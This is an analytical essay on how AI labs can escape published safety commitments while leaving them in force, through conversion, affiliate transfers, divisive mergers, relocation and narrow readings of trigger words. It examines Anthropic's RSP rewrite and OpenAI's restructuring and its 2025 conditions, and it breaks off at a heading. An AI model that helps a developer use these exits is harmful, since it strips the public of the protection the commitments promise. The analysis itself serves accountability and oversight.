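# How AI safety commitments are escaped through restructuring, affiliates and reinterpretation

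## What does it mean to escape a safety commitment without repealing it?

An AI safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise about what it will or won't do as its systems become more dangerous. Most such promises are now part of a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and when. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

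A company can usually rewrite its own policies, so outsiders have reason to discount the promises in them. Some developers respond by entrenching a promise or the body that guards it, which means deliberately making it harder to change than an ordinary company policy. At OpenAI, a nonprofit appoints the directors of the for-profit company, and at Anthropic, a trust elects most of the board. Such arrangements make repeal harder, but they do much less to prevent an exit, in which a company escapes a commitment while its text stays published and in force. The company can do this by changing its legal form, moving the work to a sister company, or interpreting a key word in the promise more narrowly than everyone had assumed.

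### The five parts of a commitment

Take an invented company, Lab X, which publishes this sentence:

> Lab X will not deploy a frontier model that crosses threshold T until safeguard S is in place.

"Frontier model" usually means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. T might be the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon, and S might be a filter that blocks requests for that help. Suppose also that Lab X's charter forbids the board to change the sentence without an outside trust's consent, and that the attorney general of Lab X's home state can sue if the company breaks it. The commitment then has five parts.

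| Part | In Lab X's case |
|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Lab X, and nobody else by name |
| What activity it covers | Deployment; training the model or using it in-house falls outside |
| Which words trigger the duty | "Deploy", "frontier model" and "crosses" |
| Who can change it | The board, with the trust's consent |
| Who can enforce it | The home state's attorney general |

A reader of the sentence alone would see only the first three, because the other two are in the charter and in state law. The company itself often decides what the trigger words mean. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, assigns "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" to a member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer.

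### Why one company's promise stops at that company

The first row of the table is weaker than it looks, because company law treats each company as a legal person separate from its owners. Each company holds its own property, makes its own contracts and owes its own debts. This separation protects shareholders from the company's creditors, including when the shareholder is another company. Companies that share a brand and a chief executive are still separate legal persons, so a promise by one does not by itself bind its parent or subsidiaries.

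Nor does it automatically bind a buyer, though here the form of the sale matters. Someone who buys Lab X's shares gets a company that still owes the promise, while the buyer personally owes nothing. Someone who buys only the model and the computers generally takes them free of the seller's promises, unless the buyer agrees to assume them or a court applies one of a few exceptions. In a full merger the surviving company inherits the obligations of both. Courts do sometimes look through the separation between companies, but common ownership is not normally enough; they want to see the corporate form abused. (All of this assumes that Lab X's sentence creates a legal duty in the first place. A policy on a website may well not.)

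Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, thinks the legal separation between companies in a group is too generous for AI. Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, describes how multinationals set up subsidiaries, often offshore, to avoid taxes and injury claims that the group should in fairness bear. He proposes that liability for injuries from AI pass up the chain of ownership until it reaches a well-funded entity with human investors and human managers. If even the top entity could not pay, its individual investors would have to. This would be a change to current law, and it concerns compensation after an injury, whereas Lab X's promise concerns what happens before one. Strine's rule would therefore make it expensive for a sister company to deploy the model without S, but would not forbid it.

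An affiliate of a lab is any company that controls the lab, is controlled by it, or has the same controller, though documents differ on how much ownership or influence counts as control. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against the stockholders' financial interests. A controlling nonprofit is an organisation without profit-seeking owners that can choose a for-profit company's directors. A purpose trust holds property, such as shares with special voting rights, to advance a stated purpose rather than to enrich named people. Because it has no beneficiaries to enforce it, its founding document normally has to name someone who can. Controlling nonprofits and purpose trusts affect who can change a safety promise, but they don't by themselves extend the promise to more companies.

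### How each exit works

Conversion removes the rule on who can change the promise. Lab X turns itself into a different kind of company and adopts a new charter that omits the trust's right of consent. The sentence about threshold T stays the same, but the board can now drop it at any ordinary meeting. Whether the trust could have blocked the conversion depends on how its veto was drafted, since a veto over changes to one sentence does not cover changes to the rest of the charter. OpenAI's restructuring is the main real case in which a conversion put this kind of protection under pressure.

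Transferring the model to an affiliate is simpler. Lab X gives the model to Lab Y, which has the same parent company and mostly the same engineers, and Lab Y releases it without S. Lab X has not broken its promise, because the promise covered only Lab X's own releases.

Dividing a company achieves the same result, but starts with one company instead of two. Some US states have statutes allowing a divisive merger, in which a company becomes two or more and allocates its assets and liabilities among them. Lab X could split into X1, which receives the promise and a little cash, and X2, which receives the model, the chips and the researchers. The promise still binds X1, but X1 no longer has a model to withhold, and anyone with a valid claim against it would be suing a nearly empty company.

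A lab can relocate to avoid enforcement. Lab X, for example, might reincorporate in another state, or release the model through a company in a country where no official has the power to sue over it. Strine worries that small tax havens will charge fees to shield the investors and managers of AI businesses from responsibility. Moving its legal home does not make a developer's dangerous model any safer, and the developer may lose few customers because software crosses borders easily.

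A lab can also escape a commitment by reading it narrowly, which takes no corporate paperwork. Lab X gives the model to two million people, calls this a "research preview", and maintains that a preview is not a deployment. Or it declares the tests inconclusive and says the model therefore has not "crossed" T. The second move is plausible because the tests often are inconclusive. Anthropic (2026), in its public log of changes to the RSP, wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for the model Claude Opus 4.6 was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's related argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because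 reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

### Open amendment and plain breach

In an exit, a company leaves the text of its safety commitment unchanged but acts in ways that, at least arguably, do not violate it. An exit differs from an open amendment, in which the company publicly changes the text, and from a plain breach, in which the text stays the same but the company's conduct violates it on a fair reading.

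Anthropic made an open amendment on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 replaced the earlier RSP. The company had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". That implied a pause if the measures were not ready. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge. In its place Anthropic commits itself to delay in two situations:

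- It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one), and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Even then the duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good.

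Anthropic kept the protections it already had in place, and the commitments it gave up were mostly about future ones. For instance, it had promised security good enough to keep state-level attackers from stealing a model, but now recommends this for the whole industry instead.

In the post announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected, that governments had moved slowly, and that no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. The policy itself adds that if one developer pauses while others press on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. According to the post, Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards for its higher levels, so it could have kept the pledge's wording but removed its substance by defining them in a way that made compliance easy. Anthropic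 rejected this option, which it said would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy.

A second quiet route was a footnote in the old policy which, as Williams and Freund point out, already let the company loosen its safeguards in some circumstances. The first version allowed this only in what amounted to an extreme emergency, and the second also allowed it when a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. So the pledge had always been conditional, although many people took it as binding and Anthropic, in their words, "failed to correct that impression". Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first. They still think it makes deployment at unacceptable risk more likely, and they worry that other companies will copy the weakening without the new reporting duties that came with it. On balance, they prefer an explained retreat to a pledge that the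 company would not have kept. On the narrow question of whether it is better to amend a commitment openly than to escape it quietly, they seem right, because anyone can compare version 2.2 with version 3.0 and see what was removed.

Still, the amendment was open partly because it was easy. Under version 3.0 the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them "in consultation with" Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which therefore has a voice but no veto. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. A developer that can amend this cheaply hardly needs an exit. It is when a promise is properly locked that conversion, transfer and the rest become attractive, so stronger entrenchment raises the pressure on every other part of the commitment. (Anthropic has kept amending. Version 3.1, from April 2026, stated more clearly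 that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, as Anthropic notes in its log of changes. A later text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has the company say that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which describes an inclination and creates no duty.)

Anthropic plainly breached its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in some small ways during the policy's first year. In an October 2024 review, the company reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and responded in part by amending the policy to extend the interval to six months.

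### What California's SB 53 adds

For most of this period, a developer that broke its own framework risked mainly its reputation. California changed that in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The Act requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines these developers by computing power and by revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

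So a company that breaches its framework now breaks the law, but it may amend the framework if it explains the change, and it does not obviously fail to comply if it keeps its conduct outside the framework's wording. A committee analysis for the California Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than a predecessor that the governor had vetoed. The Act also did not make every published promise enforceable. Anthropic, for example, complies with it through a Frontier Compliance Framework that is separate from the RSP. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still discussed the choices California faced in putting its law into practice.

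### Telling a good reason from an evasion

Companies often reorganise for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when investors want ordinary shares or a foreign market requires a local subsidiary. Old terms may also need interpreting as technology changes. When Anthropic wrote its first RSP, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By 2026 they could browse the web and run code, so somebody had to decide how the old terms applied. Some reinterpretation is plainly innocent. Readers of version 3.0 noticed that its phrase about compressing two years of progress could refer to either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and within six weeks Anthropic rewrote the passage to say that it meant capabilities.

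Timing is the most visible sign of something worse. Lab X's moving its model to Lab Y looks more suspicious in the month when tests put the model close to T than it would have years earlier. But timing is hard to interpret, as the February 2026 rewrite shows. Anthropic says that it acted before reaching the higher levels. Two weeks earlier, however, it had reported that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached the threshold of fully automating an entry-level researcher's work. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a more demanding one and dropped the accompanying promise of a written case that the company had mitigated the risks. Anthropic may have loosened a duty just before it applied, but it may equally have found that the duty was unworkable, which a company can discover only when the duty is about to apply.

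The transfer presumably had a purpose other than escaping the commitment if Lab Y releases the model with S in place, but probably not if the profit comes from leaving S out. The test is whether the transfer changed anything of substance. Strine recalls the energy company Enron, which claimed to have passed the risk of its trades to separate entities that it had funded almost entirely with its own stock. If Enron's share price collapsed, the entities that were supposed to cover its losses would collapse too. He thinks the board would have seen this if it had asked management to explain how the hedge would work.

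It also matters whether anyone consulted the people the promise protects. A promise about catastrophic risk protects the general public, so in practice the test is whether the public's stand-ins (the trust, the nonprofit's board, the attorney general and perhaps the staff) heard of the plan before it took effect and could have refused it.

An easier test, which may be better than any of these, is whether the new entity adopts the old promise in the same words. A company that reorganises for tax or investment reasons loses nothing if the new entity does this, so if Lab Y will not adopt Lab X's promise, it should be able to explain why.

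## How did OpenAI change a structure that was meant to be locked?

OpenAI rebuilt its legal structure in 2019 and again in 2025, and both times it said that its mission remained in force. But by the end of October 2025, its investors no longer had a limit on their profits, and Microsoft had rights to models that OpenAI had once reserved for its nonprofit. The nonprofit, which had originally owned everything, held about a quarter of the stock. It still chose the company's directors, a power OpenAI had planned to end until it dropped the plan after talks with two state attorneys general.

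### The nonprofit and the capped company

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab that would advance digital intelligence for the good of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors gave $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Elon Musk, according to the history that OpenAI (2024) published with a later restructuring plan. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* reports that the organisation also pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose. That is an asset lock, a rule that keeps assets dedicated to a purpose even if the organisation later converts or dissolves. But a charity can usually still swap one asset for another, such as a research lab for a block of shares, as long as it gets fair value and uses the proceeds for its purpose.

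By 2019 OpenAI expected to need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Donors were not going to give that much, so OpenAI created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company because each investor's return was limited to a fixed multiple of their investment, set at 100 for the first round, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake would otherwise have earned $50 billion, the other $49 billion would go to the nonprofit.

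The 100x cap applied only to first-round investors, though people often quote it as if it applied to everyone. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, explains that later investors negotiated their own caps. In 2021 Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the cap was in single digits. OpenAI told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, was not part of the first round. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that a rule change would let the original cap rise over time. Since OpenAI has never published the full terms, outsiders can't say how much the caps would eventually have been worth to the nonprofit.

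The nonprofit controlled the for-profit through a small management company that it wholly owned, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that OpenAI's Charter came before their returns. The Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

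The structure constrained investors tightly and the nonprofit's own board much less. It protected the mission from investors, but OpenAI had given no one outside the organisation a veto over changes to the structure. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it was committed "legally and personally" to the mission, but it also warned that it might update the structure as the world changed.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

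In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors used their strongest power and dismissed Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). The board reinstated Altman, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

The board clearly had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but it had no hold on the staff. Microsoft already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so the employees could presumably have carried on with similar work there, outside the nonprofit's reach. This would have been a transfer to another company, as when Lab X handed its model to Lab Y, except that the staff would have moved and no company would have had to sign anything. Their threat to leave was enough to reverse the dismissal. Jesse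 Fried, a Harvard law professor who studies such arrangements, told Gioino that the directors had achieved "the exact opposite of their mission".

### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion in late 2024. The money would turn into debt unless OpenAI converted by a deadline into a more traditional company whose investors could own shares without a cap on profits. A scholar of nonprofit accountability describes this condition in Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*.

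OpenAI published its plan that December. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares, and it would "run and control" the operations and business. The nonprofit would exchange its old rights for shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors at this scale wanted conventional equity. It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people who financed the mission, a restriction the purple boxes were meant to establish.

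Under this conversion, the new company would have kept the mission as its stated public benefit, but the nonprofit would have lost its power to act on it. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, warned that a rich nonprofit on the side would give the company too much leeway to become a "normal company". He wanted decisions about products and safety measures to stay answerable to the original mission (The Decoder, *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives*, 2024). The nonprofit's compensation also looked low. Press reports in January 2025 put its future stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation.

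On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and said its nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The company still planned to remove the profit caps. In a letter to employees, Altman explained that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but no longer did in a world with many strong AGI companies. This argument is slightly odd, because if competition makes enormous profits unlikely, a cap on them costs investors very little, and they would hardly insist on removing it. The late-2024 investors did insist, so they evidently thought the caps might limit their returns.

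### Why the attorneys general had leverage

A charity has no owners. It holds its assets for the public, but an ordinary member of the public generally can't sue to protect them. Donors who give money without written conditions have normally given up any say in how the charity uses it. Employees' contracts give them no right to enforce the charity's purpose, and many of OpenAI's employees owned a stake that would be easier to sell after a conversion. By law, the state attorney general represents the public. For OpenAI, that meant both Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it has its headquarters.

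The December plan threatened their position too, as Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, told them in *An Open Letter*. They were OpenAI's primary regulators because a charity controlled it. Once the charity lost control, they would no longer oversee most of the business. If they wanted to object, they had to act before the conversion.

OpenAI's deadline gave the attorneys general leverage. Even a lawsuit that OpenAI eventually won could have delayed the conversion past that date. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a news article from the time of the deal, reports that OpenAI could lose up to $10 billion from investors if it did not convert by the end of 2025. The attorneys general agreed not to sue in exchange for 20 concessions, mostly about safety and the nonprofit's powers. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta told Fortune that his office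 would "not be in court opposing" the plan. Musk, by comparison, had asked a federal judge to block the conversion while his lawsuit proceeded, and she refused in March 2025.

They could perhaps have asked for more. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of over 60 California nonprofits, wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent charity. Blue Cross of California, a health insurer, had set a precedent by giving more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving its assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. When Health Net, another Californian health insurer, became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators required 80% of its equity to go to a foundation. But a health insurer has steady premiums and a value that accountants can estimate, whereas OpenAI's value depended on raising much more money from the same investors whose shares would shrink if the charity received more.

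### What the deal of October 2025 changed

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025 and called it a recapitalisation. The for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the division of the shares:

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group | Approximate value at closing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
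| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | not stated |

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The Foundation's main power comes from a special class of shares, the Class N stock, which lets it appoint every director of the company and replace them at any time. The *Business Standard* article confuses ownership with control when it concludes from the 26% that the nonprofit has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. The nonprofit did lose some power, though. It used to manage the business through a company it wholly owned, and now it picks the people who manage the business, while its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release. Other stockholders can now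 remove directors as well, by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

The restructuring touched five locks in all:

| Lock | Who could change it | Who could object with any force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit's board | The attorneys general | Kept but weakened |
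| Profit cap | The board and the investors, by contract | The attorneys general; the new investors wanted it gone | Traded for ordinary shares |
| Full ownership of the managing company, with a claim on all profits above the caps | The nonprofit's board | The attorneys general | Traded for 26% and a warrant |
| AGI kept outside Microsoft's licence | OpenAI and Microsoft, by contract | Microsoft, and the attorneys general as guardians of the charity's assets | Traded |
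| Mission wording | The nonprofit's board | The attorneys general | Weakened in the tax filing, though the Charter stands |

Employees, donors and the public do not appear in the third column, although all of them objected. The employees had shown in 2023 that they could defeat the board without holding any legal right.

### The clause that kept AGI from Microsoft

The 2019 agreement let Microsoft commercialise only technologies that came before AGI. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Fortune at the time that OpenAI could license a technology but did not have to, and would refuse if a licence conflicted with the mission. OpenAI also said that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit to govern. The nonprofit's directors could therefore keep any AGI that OpenAI built off the market. OpenAI had also said that those directors would decide when it had reached AGI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI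 may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* notes. Microsoft reportedly worried that the directors might declare AGI early to get out of the partnership, according to Fortune (2025).

A great deal of money therefore depended on the definition of AGI, whose history Willison (2026) traces in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Since 2018, OpenAI's Charter has publicly defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and it is hard to see how anyone would test that. In December 2024, *The Information* reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement used a different definition, under which OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

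Under that definition a system could do most human jobs better than humans and still fall within Microsoft's licence, if it was not yet lucrative enough. The Charter said the same thing as before. Two companies had simply agreed in private that the word would mean something else between them, and the public, for whose benefit OpenAI had reserved AGI in the first place, found out from a leak. (How much discretion this left the nonprofit's board is unclear, since the agreement has never been published.)

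The October 2025 deal changed the consequences of AGI as well as the test for it. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Verification would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

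In return, Microsoft backed the restructuring, which by most accounts could not go ahead without its support, and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. But the nonprofit lost the part of the clause that mattered for safety, which was the power to keep AGI out of commercial use by declaring that it existed. It would have to rely instead on its general powers over directors and releases.

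In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for establishing it remained the same. On 27 April Microsoft (2026) announced that they had amended the agreement again. Its licence would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and *The Verge* came to the same conclusion. They are probably right, since exclusivity and revenue were the main things that still depended on AGI. The April announcement doesn't mention the research methods, so part of the clause may still apply to them.

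### The missing word "safely"

OpenAI dropped the word "safely" and a phrase about financial return from its mission statement in the public tax filing that US charities make each year. In its filing for 2022, OpenAI said that it aimed to build AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025, it gave its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

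A scholar writing in *Business Standard* considers the change a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. The scholar's more specific complaint is that it is hard to hold either board accountable for safety if neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it. Fried, however, told Gioino that the deletion is "not that consequential", because the attorneys general require the Foundation to attend to safety and security, and the Foundation keeps a veto on those questions.

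The new wording in the tax filing had been on OpenAI's website for years. It is the opening phrase of the Charter, and OpenAI says it rephrased its mission this way in 2019. But the wording matters more legally now. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and a mission that leaves out the word gives them, and anyone who wants to challenge them, less to rely on. The attorneys general did make the company adopt the Charter as its guiding principles, which include long-term safety. Not For Private Gain points out that the Charter is not part of the company's certificate of incorporation, as it would have to be to bind the company legally.

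Fried's view therefore seems right for as long as the 2025 agreements stand, but he is not certain that they will. He said it would not surprise him if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general to modify the terms if its structure made it hard to go public at a good price. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026.

### Musk's lawsuit

No court has yet decided whether the original promises were binding. The most serious attempt to get a ruling came from Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and later started the rival company xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to unwind the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, and return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk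 loses case against OpenAI*).

OpenAI replied that Musk's donations had come with no commitment to remain a nonprofit. It also said that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit company and left after failing to get control of it. Daniel Hemel of New York University and John Coates of Harvard, who both teach law, told the court that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

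On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland found, after about 90 minutes, that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately. Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim (The Free Press Journal, *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*), and the jurors concluded that he had known of the conduct as early as 2021. The verdict form covered only timing, The Decoder reports, so OpenAI won without a finding on whether it had broken a promise to its donors.

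A time limit on suing makes it harder to challenge a restructuring carried out in stages. Musk said he grasped the full extent of the change only in 2023. Each earlier step had come with an explanation of why the mission was safe, and a donor who believed the explanations and waited could lose the right to sue over the first steps. But OpenAI had publicly announced the capped-profit company in March 2019, and Musk was better informed than almost any other donor could be.

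Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and in June his lawyer still described the appeal as a plan, according to Eadicicco and Duffy in *OpenAI files for IPO*. Later headlines about a Musk appeal can mislead, because the appeal that International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes as under way is xAI's, in a separate trade secrets case. On the charity suit, the article reports only that Musk vowed to appeal.

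### Whether the nonprofit made a good bargain

The best case for OpenAI starts with money. The $10 billion it expected to need in 2019 was a tiny fraction of the real cost. By October 2025 Altman was talking about $1.4 trillion in financial obligations over the next few years. Donors could never have provided that, and investors with capped returns probably wouldn't have. The nonprofit kept the right to choose the directors, and it turned $137 million in cash donations, plus some computing credits, into shares worth about $130 billion. Its old claim on profits above the caps would have paid nothing until investors had received their full returns, which might never have happened. Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, stresses in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation now has access to major resources "before AGI arrives". He announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for curing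 diseases and protecting society against risks from AI.

The strongest objection to the deal is that the nonprofit sold the rights that would matter most if OpenAI succeeded. The caps were meant for a world in which AGI makes a few investors extraordinarily rich. By giving up its claim on profits above the caps, the nonprofit loses little if that world never comes, but an enormous sum if it does. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers counselled the Foundation's board, which approved the terms unanimously. Outsiders can't check the price, because OpenAI has disclosed neither the old caps nor the full terms of the warrant. Not For Private Gain adds that the warrant rewards the Foundation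 for rapid growth, which is an uncomfortable incentive for the body that is supposed to stop unsafe releases.

Critics also doubt that the nonprofit really controls the company. When the deal closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", arguing that there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. That is a little unfair to the directors of 2023, who tried and failed. Successors who tried again would face the same staff and far more investors.

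OpenAI's need for capital is a strong argument for removing the profit caps, because investors had made that a condition of their money. It is a much weaker argument for ending nonprofit control. In December 2024 OpenAI said it needed a structure without that control to raise enough money, but it later kept the control and still raised the money. SoftBank, the Japanese conglomerate, completed a $41 billion investment within about two months of the restructuring deal, and OpenAI raised $122 billion in a round in March 2026.

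## Do the 2025 conditions on OpenAI close the exits?

The conditions that OpenAI accepted in October 2025 block most of the ways its for-profit company could escape its safety commitments on its own. They do much less to stop the nonprofit's board from letting the company escape them, and nine of that board's eleven members also sit on the company's board.

The conditions are in two documents, a California memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025 and a Delaware Statement of No Objection. The California Department of Justice (2025) has published the memorandum in full, and the main terms of the Delaware statement appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In a report on the deal's first year, Not For Private Gain (2026) compared the documents paragraph by paragraph and found a Delaware counterpart for nearly every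 promise in the memorandum. The exceptions are specific to California and cover where OpenAI keeps its headquarters and charitable assets, and notice before a headquarters moves.

### Whom the memorandum binds

The memorandum has two parties, the attorney general of California and the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. The for-profit company is not a party, although many paragraphs describe what it will do. If the company breaks one of these promises, the attorney general's claim under the memorandum is against the nonprofit, which would then have to use its control to make the company comply. That works only while the nonprofit has control. (The text defines "OpenAI" to include the nonprofit's subsidiaries, so a court might decide that some promises reach further.)

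The nonprofit can't withdraw on its own, because under paragraph 27 the memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing. The memorandum also has no expiry date. But a future attorney general could agree to end it without asking Delaware or anyone else, so the conditions depend on who holds that office as well as on OpenAI.

The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where the attorney general could ask for an order to enforce a promise. He could also argue that he never validly gave up his objection, because he relied on information from OpenAI and reserved all his other rights. In practice this is a weak threat, because investors have put more than $100 billion into the new company since the deal closed, and few judges would want to unwind that.

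### What the company needs the nonprofit's consent for

Lab X, the invented company introduced earlier, escaped its trust's veto by converting into a new kind of company with a new charter. Paragraph 7 of the memorandum restricts that exit for OpenAI's company, which needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend its governance guidelines or the charter article that states the mission. It also needs approval to issue more Class N stock or to create other stock that votes on directors, except for some issues of a separate Class B stock, whose voting rights the memorandum does not describe. Any change to its charter or bylaws that would disproportionately harm the Class N holder, "including by way of merger or otherwise", needs approval too.

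The reference to mergers matters because the company could get around a veto that covered only amendments. It could set up a shell company whose charter had no Class N stock, and then merge into it. The company could then argue that nobody had amended the old charter, which had disappeared along with the old company. Delaware courts have sometimes accepted this kind of argument, so careful lawyers mention mergers expressly.

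Paragraph 7 also requires the company to get approval for "any sale of material assets" and for a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a venture-capital term that usually means a merger or a sale of the whole business. This would have stopped Lab X from selling its model to an outside buyer without approval. But licensing a model or putting it into a joint venture may not count as a sale. The assets must also be material to the company and its subsidiaries "taken as a whole". One model and the team that built it could be a modest part of OpenAI's assets, so selling them might not need approval even if they posed most of the danger.

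The nonprofit alone gives or refuses all these consents. At best, the attorney general hears about a change beforehand:

| Change | Nonprofit's role | Notice to California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the company's mission | Must consent | 21 days |
| Cutting the rights of the Class N stock | Must consent | 21 days, if the cut is material |
| Change of control of the company | Must consent, if it is a sale or a Deemed Liquidation Event | 21 days |
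| Sale of material assets without a change of control | Must consent | None specified |
| Amending the governance guidelines | Must consent | None specified |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | Consent assumed, though paragraph 7 doesn't list it | 21 days |
| Cutting the authority of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Decides, since the committee is its own | "Advance notice", with no number of days |
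| Amending the contract that gives the SSC its approval right | Must agree, as a party | A copy, "promptly" |
| Giving up the Class N stock | Decides | Not listed by name; probably counts as a change of control |

Twenty-one days is short compared with Jennings's review of the 2025 deal, which took more than a year and for which she hired outside counsel and the investment bank Moelis. Paragraph 20 of the memorandum gives California some protection, since the 21 days do not start until the notice includes all the material facts, and its attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. He still has no express veto, so to stop a change he would have to go to court and show that the nonprofit's directors were breaching their duties, which he could have done without the memorandum. A funding deadline also gave him leverage in 2025, and there may not be one next time.

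### The nonprofit can give up control

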